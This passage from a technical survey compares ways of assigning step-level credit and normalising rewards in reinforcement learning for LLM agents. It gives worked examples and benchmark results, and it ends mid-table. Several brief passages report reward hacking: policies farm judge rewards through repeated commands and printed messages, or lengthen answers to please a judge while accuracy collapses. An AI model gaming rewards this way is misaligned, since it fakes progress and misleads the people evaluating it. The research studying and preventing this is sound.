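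Li and colleagues call this "divergent anchor bias", but by the distinction above it is mostly noise. Suppose A succeeds 85% of the time and B 50%, and a group contains seven tries of A and one of B. B scores higher than A if it succeeds and A fails at least once, which happens in $0.5 \times (1 - 0.85^7)$, or 34%, of cases. When B fails, it almost always scores lower. A single update can therefore favor the worse action, although updates favor the better one on average over many groups.

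The problem grows during training. A competent policy mostly repeats the same actions and tries others only occasionally, so more comparisons have many samples of one action and few of another. It also recovers more easily from poor actions, so they more often end in success. In ALFWorld, the share of anchor states with such unbalanced samples rose from 9% to 28%, and the reward oscillated late in training.

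Their correction, ECPO, has two parts. It first pools all the turns that took the same action and pulls the average return of each action towards the average for the state:

$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u \bar G_u + \kappa\,\mu}{n_u + \kappa}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of times the rollouts took action $u$, $\bar G_u$ is its average return, $\mu$ is the average for the state, and $\kappa$ is 2. This is the same as giving every action two extra tries that each return $\mu$. B's estimate falls from 1.00 to 0.92, and A's rises from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO converts these estimates into advantages by subtracting the state's average and dividing by the standard deviation of the estimates.

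The second part is a gate, which multiplies the step-level advantage by

$$\rho = \tanh\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau}\right)\frac{B}{B+W}$$

where $n$ is the number of turns in the comparison, $\tau$ is 2, $B$ is the variance between the averages of the different actions, and $W$ is the variance among tries of the same action. If rollouts that took the same action ended very differently, $W$ is large and the gate nearly closes.

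In the example, the gate accounts for almost all of the reduction in B's credit. The first correction lowers B's advantage only from +1.40 to +1.34, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes most of it. The gate is about 0.02, which cuts B's final credit to +0.03. But in their experiments, Li and colleagues kept the gate at 0.5 or higher for the anchor states they used. With that floor, B would get +0.67, more than under GiGPO. They also gave no step-level credit to states near the start of a rollout or to states where every rollout took the same action. They did not test these choices separately in their ablations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the mechanism they describe.

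With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECPO raised success from GiGPO's 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld, and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop, averaged over three seeds. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. The standard deviation of the late reward fell from 0.746 to 0.555. Larger groups also helped, as expected if noise is the problem. GiGPO's success on ALFWorld was 71.9% with four rollouts per group, 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten. ECPO's extra calculation took 0.3 seconds per update.

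### Learned predictors

A learned predictor can draw on thousands of earlier rollouts instead of the eight in the current group. In SPA-RL, as Zhang describes it, a small neural network gives each situation a progress score between 0 and 1, and each step's credit is the change in that score. If the score goes from 0.1 to 0.5, then to 0.4 and finally to 0.9, the three steps receive +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5. These credits add up to the total rise of 0.8, so the method in effect divides the final result among the steps. Each credit lies between −1 and 1, and the network takes very little compute to run.

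*T2SPO* (2026) predicts progress without training a predictor. It gives records of earlier successful rollouts to TabPFN, a ready-made model that predicts from a table of examples, and uses the predicted progress as extra credit. The paper reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

If a progress network scores pages that list waterproof shoes too highly, it will do so in every rollout, so its error is mainly a bias. Rewarding the agent only for changes in the score limits the effect of this bias, because the agent loses the undeserved reward when it leaves the page. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation.

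Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use a second language model as the predictor and keep training it alongside the policy. Each round of their method, iStar, goes as follows:

1. The policy produces a group of rollouts, and the final reward sorts them into better and worse ones.
2. The second model learns from pairs of these rollouts to give the better one a higher probability, relative to the policy that produced them. The training method is a form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is common for learning from human preferences.
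3. Each step receives a reward that depends on how much more probable the second model finds it than the policy did.
4. The algorithm normalises these rewards over all steps in the group and adds them, with a weight, to the advantage of the whole rollout.

The step reward is

$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid h_k)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that produced the rollout, $a_k$ the agent's reasoning and action at step $k$, and $h_k$ everything before it. With $\beta = 0.1$, an action that the second model considers twice as probable earns 0.069, and one it considers half as probable earns −0.069. The logarithm has no fixed upper or lower limit.

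Liu and colleagues show that this training fits a model in which the chance of one rollout beating another depends on the difference between their summed step rewards:

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k r_k^+ - \sum_k r_k^-\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The final rewards therefore train only the sums. Scoring a rollout's two steps 0.3 and 0 fits the data exactly as well as scoring them 0 and 0.3. Comparisons across many rollouts reduce this ambiguity, but a useless habit that is common in successful rollouts will still earn credit. This biases the rewards, although continual retraining may let the second model correct the bias.

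On WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B, adding iStar to RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, raised success from 77.4% to 86.5%, compared with 84.1% for GiGPO. In VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as an image, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. These figures are averages of the best validation scores over three seeds. In a single-seed test, success was 93.0% with iStar, 87.5% with the puzzle's built-in step penalties, and 85.9% with the final reward alone.

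Absolute scores from different papers are hard to compare. On WebShop, plain GRPO with the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% here and 66.1% in the GiGPO paper. This 14-point gap is larger than either method's gain over GRPO.

iStar's main drawback, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation, is that it needs a second language model that must be stored, trained and run on every step. But it works where states never recur. They also tested it on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations in which another model grades how well the agent achieved its goal. In hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the conversation partner, the score of a Llama 3.1 8B agent rose from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10. Unlike GiGPO, a predictor trained on other tasks can also give different scores to the steps in a group where every rollout failed.

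### The rising probability of the right answer

When the developer knows the correct answer to a question, the policy itself can serve as a measuring instrument. The method IGPO pays each search or tool call for the change it makes to the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, set out the calculation. After each turn, they take the model's probability for every token of the correct answer and form the geometric mean, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The information gain of turn $k$ is

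$$\text{ig}_k = \pi(a^* \mid q, \tau_{\le k}) - \pi(a^* \mid q, \tau_{\le k-1})$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer, $q$ the question and $\tau_{\le k}$ the rollout up to and including turn $k$. The gain lies between −1 and 1. It costs one additional pass of the model over the answer at each turn.

Suppose the question is where the director of a film was born, and the model initially gives the right city a probability of 0.05. The first search finds the director's name and raises the probability to 0.08. The second finds a biography and raises it to 0.80. The first search therefore gains only 0.03 and the second gains 0.72, although the second would have been impossible without the first. IGPO partly corrects for this by adding the discounted gains of later turns to each turn's credit.

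Other errors remain. A page that lists the right city among many others may raise that city's probability without supporting it as the answer. If the model already knows the answer, even an excellent search earns little. Chen, Zong and colleagues point out that one very helpful result uses up much of the possible gain, leaving less for later turns, even good ones. These errors recur in the same circumstances, so they are mainly biases. Using the known answer limits them, because searches can't earn much over a whole rollout unless the right answer ends up more probable.

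*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) tested a variant that measures the gain with a frozen copy of the original model, so that the measure doesn't change during training. The variant uses the change in the logarithm of the probability rather than in the probability itself. Observed values ranged from −17 to +29, whereas a change in probability can't exceed 1 in either direction. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.3 on the logarithmic scale and 0.009 on the ordinary one, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.59 and 0.4. The two versions can therefore rank the same searches differently.

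Dou trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, and measured F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The model's F1 started at 0.252 and reached 0.518 with information gain, while GRPO with the final reward alone peaked at 0.430 and then collapsed to 0. About half the difference between 0.518 and 0.430 comes from fewer answers in the wrong format. Among correctly formatted answers, the scores work out to about 0.59 and 0.54.

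Each group contained only two rollouts, which makes dead groups common and favours any method that adds a second signal. The two methods performed equally well at step 50, so information gain helped by allowing training to continue. However, the share of exactly correct answers peaked at 24.2% at step 100 and fell to 15.0% by step 200, while F1 kept rising.

### Rules and judges

If a developer can describe a good turn, a few lines of code may be enough to reward it. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in exactly two turns, a Wikipedia search and then an answer. The search turn could earn up to 0.2 for a working tool call and up to 0.5 for results that contained the answer. The answer turn could earn up to 0.2 for its format and 1 for an exact match.

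MT-GRPO normalises the search rewards and the final rewards separately within the group. The answer turn gets only the advantage from the final rewards, while the search turn gets its own advantage plus a discounted share of the final one.

| Training | Working tool calls (maximum 0.2) | Exact match (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| Final reward only | 0 | 0 |
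| All rewards added up at the end | 0.2 | 0.335 |
| Search rewards paid at the search turn | 0.2 | 0.501 |

The agent stopped using the search tool when trained on the final reward alone. The last two rows use the same rewards, so their results differ because of how the algorithm normalises those rewards and which turn it credits.

The checks take almost no compute, but using them to compare actions takes much more as tasks get longer. To compare several actions from the same situation at every turn, MT-GRPO needs $G^{K-1}$ rollouts for groups of $G$ and tasks of $K$ turns. With groups of eight, that is 8 rollouts for two turns and 4,096 for five. Every rollout must also have the same number of turns. For longer searches, Wei and colleagues therefore used PPO, whose value function can use turn-level rewards without this branching.

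A rule like this has almost no noise because the same turn always gets the same score. Its error is the difference between what it checks and what the developer wants. For example, an agent can earn 0.7 for a successful search and still misread the result, and a search that rules out a wrong answer earns little.

A language-model judge can assess turns that no simple rule covers. For their PPO experiments, Wei and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate each turn. Adding these ratings to the final reward raised average exact match across seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.432 to 0.447. The gain is much smaller than in the two-turn experiment, but there the agent trained on the final reward alone had failed completely.

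*AgentEvolver* (2025) uses a simpler scale, in which a judge labels each step good or bad and the step earns +1 or −1 before normalisation. This avoids calibrating a finer scale for every task, but a decisive step counts the same as a mildly useful one. Judges add some noise because they may rate similar turns differently. Their bias is the greater danger in training, because a policy can learn to do more of whatever that bias rewards.

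### Formal predicates

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such judgements harder to exploit by dividing them into small conditions and checking as many as possible with code. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a software fault, repairing it and testing the repair. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language designed for machine-checked proofs, and adds conditions that must hold at the end of each stage. After the agent has carried out the plan, a model assigns each step the agent took to a stage. Lean or Python programs test the conditions they can decide, and a language model judges the rest.

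A stage earns +1 if its conditions hold and −1 if they do not. The final reward is also +1 or −1. The algorithm multiplies the stage reward by 0.5 in a successful rollout and by 0.2 in a failed one, then adds it to the final reward. Steps in a successful rollout therefore score 1.5 or 0.5, and steps in a failed one score −0.8 or −1.2, so a failed rollout scores lower than a successful one even if it passes every stage.

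Fixed rules also penalise individual steps for behaviour such as running the same command three times in a row, printing constant text or doing nothing. A penalised step scores −1 or lower, even in a successful rollout. Avoiding this behaviour earns no bonus, so the agent can't collect points from the rules.

The algorithm uses the stage and step rewards only in groups where no rollout succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups it relies on the final reward, which separates the rollouts well. It also compares steps only with others from the same kind of stage, so it doesn't require identical states as GiGPO does.

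In a 30-step training run on software repair, Qwen-3.5-9B rose from 44.0% to 56.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. With only the final reward, GRPO improved for 15 steps and then fell back to roughly its starting level. A longer run on software and terminal tasks brought the 9B model to 64.2%. The larger Qwen-3.8-27B started at 83.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and gained only 1.2 points, but rose from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

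Without the step penalties, the same 30-step run reached only 49.4%. The policy learned to get rewards from the judge through useless actions, such as printing messages and repeating harmless commands. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the full method almost eliminated this repetition.

Lean only checks how the conditions combine; language models still write the conditions, divide the rollout into stages and judge many of the facts. Wang, Friedland and colleagues used another model to review 1,200 rollouts and found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the stage assignments and 4.8% of the stage rewards. One common cause was that the judge saw only part of a long record. Even a low average error rate can rise during training, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns undeserved rewards.

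The method is also the most elaborate of those described here. Training the 9-billion-parameter model took 160 hours on 64 H200 GPUs, with 1,024 rollouts per update, and language models had to translate the plans and annotate the rollouts.

### Costs, ranges and errors compared

The ranges below apply before normalisation and weighting, and assume a final reward of 1 for GiGPO and ECPO.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Range | Main error |
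|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | States that recur exactly | 0.15% more time | 0 to 1 | Noise, with some bias if identical states hide different progress |
| ECPO | Recurring states and matching actions | A further 0.1% | 0 to 1 | Noise, partly corrected |
| SPA-RL | Earlier rollouts to train a progress network | Very low | −1 to 1 | Bias |
| iStar | Better and worse rollouts to compare | A second language model, trained throughout | No fixed limit | Bias towards habits common in successes |
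| IGPO | The correct answer | One pass over the answer per turn | −1 to 1 | Bias |
| CIGPO | The correct answer and a frozen model | One pass over the answer per turn | −17 to +29 observed | Bias |
| MT-GRPO | Rules for a good turn | Cheap checks, but rollouts multiply with turns | 0 to 0.7 | Bias |
| AgentEvolver's judge | A language model that can assess a step | Judging every step | −1 or +1 | Bias, with some noise |
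| Lean4AgenticRL | A plan with checkable stages | Several language-model tasks per rollout | −1 or +1 per stage, −1 or 0 per step | Bias, limited by fixed penalties |

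## Putting intermediate and final rewards on one scale

A final reward usually lies between 0 and 1, while the intermediate rewards in CIGPO ranged from −17 to +29. If a developer simply added rewards on such different scales, the intermediate reward would determine almost every update. Normalisation puts the two on a common scale, but the choice of method can change which rollout in a group the update encourages most.

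A developer has to decide:

- whether to add the rewards and normalise the sum, or to normalise each kind separately and then add;
- whether to divide by the standard deviation or only subtract the mean;
- which scores the mean and standard deviation should cover, such as one task's rollouts, all turns with the same number, the whole batch, or successful rollouts only.

### Adding before or after normalising

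Suppose four rollouts of one task earn final rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their intermediate rewards total 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. The only successful rollout has the lowest intermediate total, perhaps because it took a short route that passed few progress checks.

| | Rollout 1 (success) | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate total | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
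| **Added, then normalised** | 1.64 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −1.04 |
| Final reward, normalised | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Intermediate total, normalised | −1.26 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| **Normalised separately, then added** | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.06 | −1.21 |

Adding the two rewards before normalising gives the successful rollout a much larger advantage than the others, and gives all three failures negative advantages. Normalising the rewards separately and weighting them equally gives the largest advantage to rollout 2, which failed, and a small positive advantage to rollout 3.

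The results differ because the final rewards in this group have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the intermediate totals one of only 0.16. In the plain sum, the final rewards therefore dominate. Dividing each kind by its own standard deviation gives both the same spread. The relation between the two procedures is exact:

$$\frac{(F_i - \bar F) + (P_i - \bar P)}{\sigma_{F+P}} = \frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_{F+P}}\left[\frac{F_i - \bar F}{\sigma_F} + \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_F}\cdot\frac{P_i - \bar P}{\sigma_P}\right]$$

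Here $F_i$ and $P_i$ are the final reward and intermediate total of rollout $i$, and $\sigma_{F+P}$ is the standard deviation of their sum. Apart from an overall factor, adding the rewards before normalising is the same as normalising them separately and giving the intermediate rewards a weight λ of $\sigma_P/\sigma_F$, which is 0.37 here. The developer doesn't choose this weight, and it changes with every group. If the reward for success were 10 instead of 1, λ would fall to 0.037 and the intermediate rewards would hardly matter.

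Separate normalisation makes the weight λ explicit, but the developer still has to choose it. In this example, the successful rollout outranks rollout 2 only if λ is below about 0.91, and the update still encourages rollout 2 unless λ is below about 0.46. These thresholds apply only to this group, so no single λ can guarantee the right order in every group.

If the developer subtracts the means but does not divide, the order of the two steps doesn't matter, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Both orders give 0.55, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.35.

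### GDPO

The best-known case for separate normalisation comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each kind of reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the resulting advantages, with weights if some rewards matter more than others.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

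The last step shifts and rescales every advantage in the batch by the same amounts, so it can't change their order within a group. It does make training more stable, since some runs without it failed to converge.

Their main example has two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each rollout has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Suppose one rollout scores 0 on both rewards. If the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives ±0.71 when one reward differs and ±1.41 when both do. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version, used in the four-rollout example, would give ±1 and ±2.)

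GDPO thus preserves a difference that GRPO discards. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and find that GDPO produces more, with the gap growing as rollouts and rewards are added. But more distinct advantages are not necessarily better, since separate normalisation also gives every rollout a different advantage in the four-rollout example but puts the rollouts in the wrong order.

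One of Liu and colleagues' examples is also wrong. Three rollouts with first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1) each total 1, and they write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would all be zero, because each rollout's second reward is one minus its first, so the normalised values cancel.

The tool-calling experiments are more persuasive. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question, for 100 steps. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measured how well the model's tool calls matched the right ones, and a format reward of 0 or 1 checked the layout of the response. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. All results for trained models are averages over five runs.

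| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest but appear at both model sizes. The 0% came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without division by the standard deviation. It earned about as much correctness reward in training as it did with GDPO, but it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The reward ranges suggest a more specific explanation. Correctness can differ by 6 points between two responses, and format by only 1. In a group where only the format differs, GRPO's division scales that difference up to match those in other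 groups, while subtracting the mean alone leaves it small next to the correctness differences elsewhere. A developer who drops the standard deviation therefore needs to give the rewards comparable ranges by hand.

This experiment gave both rewards once per response, so it tests how to combine two scores but not how to divide credit between turns. Accuracy on the benchmark's multi-turn tasks was very low with both methods. It rose from 2.0% with GRPO to 2.5% with GDPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and from 3.1% to 4.6% at 3 billion. Liu and colleagues also tested reward weights and gating on mathematics and code.

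### When every rollout fails

In a dead group where every rollout fails, the intermediate rewards are the only signal. If the final rewards are all 0 and the intermediate totals are the same as before, both orders of normalising give −1.26, 1.26, 0.63 and −0.63.

This may be what the developer wants, since rollout 2 apparently made three times as much progress as rollout 1. But suppose the totals are 0.302, 0.306, 0.305 and 0.303. The differences are a hundred times smaller and could easily be noise in the scorer. The mean is 0.304 and the standard deviation 0.0016, so the advantages are again −1.26, 1.26, 0.63 and −0.63. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best of four almost identical failures the same advantage as the best of four very different ones.

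Developers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero, but this helps only if the constant is large compared with the noise. Subtracting only the mean would leave advantages between −0.002 and +0.002. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would also keep them small, between about −0.013 and +0.013 if that standard deviation were 0.16.

Long tasks make this a common situation, and Progressive Point Matching did much worse on long problems with division by the standard deviation.

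### Which turns to compare

When every turn receives a reward, the choice of comparison set also matters. Suppose four search agents each make two searches. Their first searches raise the probability of the right answer by 0.02, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04, and their second searches raise it by 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60.

If the developer pools all eight searches, the mean reward is 0.32. The best first search gets −0.91 and the worst second search gets +0.63 because second searches tend to have higher rewards. If the developer compares first searches only with first searches and second searches only with second searches, the best in each group gets +1.41 and the worst gets −1.41. This is fairer to the first searches, but a reward difference of 0.02 now counts as much as one of 0.10.

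*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) pools all the turns of one task's rollouts when normalising rewards, so that turns with systematically larger rewards keep their relative size. The paper trains search agents without known answers. Its method groups the sampled final answers by meaning and rewards a turn for making its own rollout's answer more probable, especially if many rollouts agree on that answer and the search results support it. After normalising, it adds the discounted rewards of later turns, as IGPO does.

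Hu and colleagues' main experiments don't isolate the effect of the choice of pool, but do show some value in keeping turns separate. When they added up the turn rewards and gave every token in a rollout the same advantage, average F1 on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 44.5% to 42.8%.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, compare turns that have the same turn number. Their agent practises dementia care with a simulated patient and earns a turn reward when the patient's distress or resistance falls. Most turns change nothing, so a typical group might contain seven rewards of 0 and one of 1. Standard normalisation gives the seven −0.38 each and the other +2.65, as it does for one success in eight. Song and colleagues object that this penalises turns in which the agent did nothing wrong, and they replace the scores with ranks between −1 and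 1. The seven tied turns then get −0.14 each and the other gets +1. The penalty is smaller but remains, because ranks centred on zero must also sum to zero. Ranks ignore the size of differences, so they enlarge trivial ones too.

Turn numbers are a rough basis for comparing rollouts on long tasks. At turn 12, one shopping agent may be choosing a size while another is still searching. Few rollouts may reach turn 40, which leaves little to compare there. GiGPO's anchor states avoid the first problem, but only where states recur.

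### Comparing only correct answers

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prevents incorrect answers from earning intermediate credit by leaving them out when it compares reasoning quality. A judge model scores the reasoning in each correct answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The algorithm normalises these scores among the correct answers only and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If a group contains fewer than two correct answers, the extra term is zero.

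The four-rollout example has only one success, so PAPO gives the same advantages as GRPO with the final reward alone: 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. When every rollout fails, PAPO gives no signal. It is designed for late in training, when most groups contain only correct answers, so GRPO gives no signal for them. By the end of one run, 69% of answers had zero advantage under GRPO and about 44% under PAPO.

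On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 46.3% with GRPO and then fell to 43.0%, while PAPO reached 51.3%. The alternatives that Tan and colleagues tried show which parts of the method matter:

| Training signal | Peak score on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
| Final reward only | 46.3% |
| Final reward multiplied by the judge's score | 46.7% |
| Separate normalisation over all answers, with wrong answers scored 0 | 49.6% |
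| Separate normalisation over correct answers only (PAPO) | 51.3% |

Multiplying the intermediate and final rewards also gives failed attempts no credit, but it barely helped. The final rewards dominate the single normalisation that follows, much as they do when the two rewards are added before normalising.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the judge's scores with random ones. Training did worse than plain GRPO and deteriorated late in the run. Normalisation makes random differences as large as real ones, so this result is direct evidence that filling dead groups with an uninformative signal harms training.

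Even when reasoning scores are compared only among correct answers, a correct answer can receive a lower total reward than a wrong one. Suppose ten of 16 answers are correct, and the judge gives nine of them a score of 1 and the tenth 0.5. The tenth gets +0.77 for being correct and −3 for its reasoning, a total of −2.23, while each wrong answer gets −1.29. With groups of eight, which Tan and colleagues used in their main runs, a correct answer always receives a higher total than a wrong one if the two rewards are weighted equally.

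PAPO's larger problem on long agent tasks is that it rarely applies early in training. It needs at least two successes in a group, and if an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, only 5.7% of groups of eight attempts contain that many.

### Keeping failures below successes

HERO, by contrast, grades failures as well as successes but keeps their scores in separate ranges. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a rule-based checker, which marks an answer right or wrong, with a reward model that gives it a continuous score. Within each of the two groups, they rescale the reward model's scores $s$ to

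$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it accepts the answer} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in that group. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, no rejected answer can earn more than an accepted one.

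Using the intermediate totals in the four-rollout example as scores gives rewards of 0.95, 0.05, 0.017 and −0.05. GRPO then gives advantages of 1.73, −0.47, −0.55 and −0.71. The successful rollout has by far the highest advantage, and the update discourages the most promising failed rollout the least.

This protection doesn't extend to dead groups. The rescaling stretches even trivial differences over the full range from −α to α. If GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, α cancels and the advantages return to full size. HERO also weights each problem between 0.5 and 2, giving more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely. The same division would cancel that weight, so it can help only if the developer applies it to the advantages or skips the division.

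Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. On four benchmarks whose answers are also easy to check, the average score was 62.0% with HERO, 58.3% with the checker alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. On two benchmarks whose answers are hard to check, it was 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the checker alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. A narrow range (α = 0.05) worked best on easily checked problems, while wider ranges (α = 0.1 or 0.2) helped on mixed ones.

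Most of the benefit came from grading the rejected answers. Grading only those, with a flat reward for accepted answers, already produced 61.4% on the easily checked benchmarks. Checker errors may explain the apparent conflict with PAPO, which ignores wrong answers. On a set of answers that are hard to check, the best rule-based checker rejected almost a third of the correct ones, and the reward model can give some of these partial credit. An agent task with a sound final test would not have such errors to correct, though grading failures could still help there when successes are rare.

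### Fixed scales

Another way to avoid inflating small differences is to normalise with constants instead of each group's own statistics. PRPO, from Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, does this for reasoning steps. It cuts an answer into segments at points where the policy was especially uncertain about the next token, and a process reward model scores each segment between 0 and 1. Every token in a segment then gets the advantage

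$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar R)$$

where $r$ is the segment's score, $R$ is the final reward and $\bar R$ is the group's average final reward. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The final reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty for length.

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. The final term adds 1.5 to every segment of that answer and subtracts 0.5 from every segment of the others. A segment scoring 0.6 then gets +1.85 in the correct answer and −0.15 in a wrong one. In a wrong answer, the update encourages only segments that score above about 0.64.

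With this scale, scores of 0.302 and 0.306 produce advantages only 0.014 apart. But in a group where every answer is wrong, both advantages are about −0.68, so the update discourages everything the policy did. A fixed scale keeps small differences small, but its baseline may not fit the task.

The shift by the final reward is meant to prevent a collapse that Ding and colleagues observed when they trained on process scores alone. The answers of a 7-billion-parameter model grew shorter until it wrote only meaningless fragments. Their explanation concerns the probability of reaching a good later step. If the $t$ steps before it have an average advantage of $-a$ and the good step has an advantage of $+b$, the change in the logarithm of that probability is roughly proportional to

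$$b - a\,t$$

If ten steps at −0.2 are followed by one at +1, the total is −1. The update makes the policy less likely to reach the good step, even though it reinforces that step. Over many updates, this favours stopping early. The argument assumes that updates for different steps have similar strength and don't interfere with one another. Ding and colleagues describe their proof as incomplete.

Tan and colleagues also saw a collapse when they trained on a judge's scores alone, but their model's answers grew longer. The judge scored whole answers and tended to favour long ones. Within 100 training steps, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% while the judge's scores approached their maximum. Training on process scores alone can therefore fail by making answers either shorter or longer, depending on whether additional steps in an answer lower or raise the reward.

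Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, when trained with PRPO, compared with 61.2% with GRPO. Replacing the constants with statistics from the current rollouts gave nearly the same best score, 64.0%, but accuracy dropped suddenly to almost 0% from the sixth pass through the data. Ding and colleagues suggest that once most steps are good, a necessary step with a slightly lower score becomes an outlier and receives a very large penalty. The same inflation of small differences occurs in dead groups. Running the process reward model increased the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds.

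### Fixing the sign in search agents

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, apply an even simpler fixed rule to search agents. A judge model scores each search turn between 0 and 1 on criteria such as relevance and consistency. Their rule, ReNorm, adds the final reward $r_o$, which is 0 or 1, to the turn's score $\hat r_p$ and subtracts 1:

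$$r_p = \hat r_p + r_o - 1$$

A turn with a score of 0.6 earns +0.6 if the final answer is right and −0.4 if it is wrong. A turn's reward is never positive in a failed rollout or negative in a successful one. The last turn receives the final reward.

The rule subtracts 1 because Xu and colleagues assume that the average turn score and the average final reward are each about one half. This assumption fails on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time and its turns score 0.5 on average, the average reward per turn is −0.45. PPO, which they use for training, can subtract much of this offset through its value function. However, each further turn still lowers the expected total reward when the agent is likely to fail and raises it when the agent is likely to succeed, so the rule could affect how long the agent searches. In their runs, a 3-billion-parameter agent settled on one search per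 question, which they consider appropriate for the training data.

They compared ReNorm with other ways of combining the same rewards on three question-answering benchmarks:

| Method | Average share of exact matches |
|---|---|
| Raw process and final rewards | 0.38 |
| Process rewards rescaled so that each rollout's total lies between 0 and 1 | 0.44 |
| All process rewards added to the final reward | 0.45 |
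| ReNorm | 0.49 |
| ReNorm, with a judge that has no written principles | 0.36 |

The choice of scale changed results by up to 0.11, and removing the judge's principles lowered them by slightly more. In a wider test on seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with the full method scored 0.40, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for three agents trained on final rewards only. When Xu and colleagues used general-purpose models as judges, the results were only 0.33 to 0.35. Those judges often failed to produce a usable score, and calibrating the scale could not make up for that.

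### Two baselines for sales agents

DuCA normalises over the batch. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) developed it for sales dialogues, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. Fixed rules score each turn for repetition, length and style, and the final reward depends on whether the customer agrees to buy and whether the agent complied with regulations.

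DuCA trains two value functions, one for the turn rewards and one for the final reward. It uses them to compute two advantages for each turn, normalises each kind over the batch, and takes their weighted sum. Without the value functions, batch normalisation would make rollouts with easy customers look good and those with difficult customers look bad. The value functions correct for much of this difference in difficulty before normalisation.

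| Training method | Sales made | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
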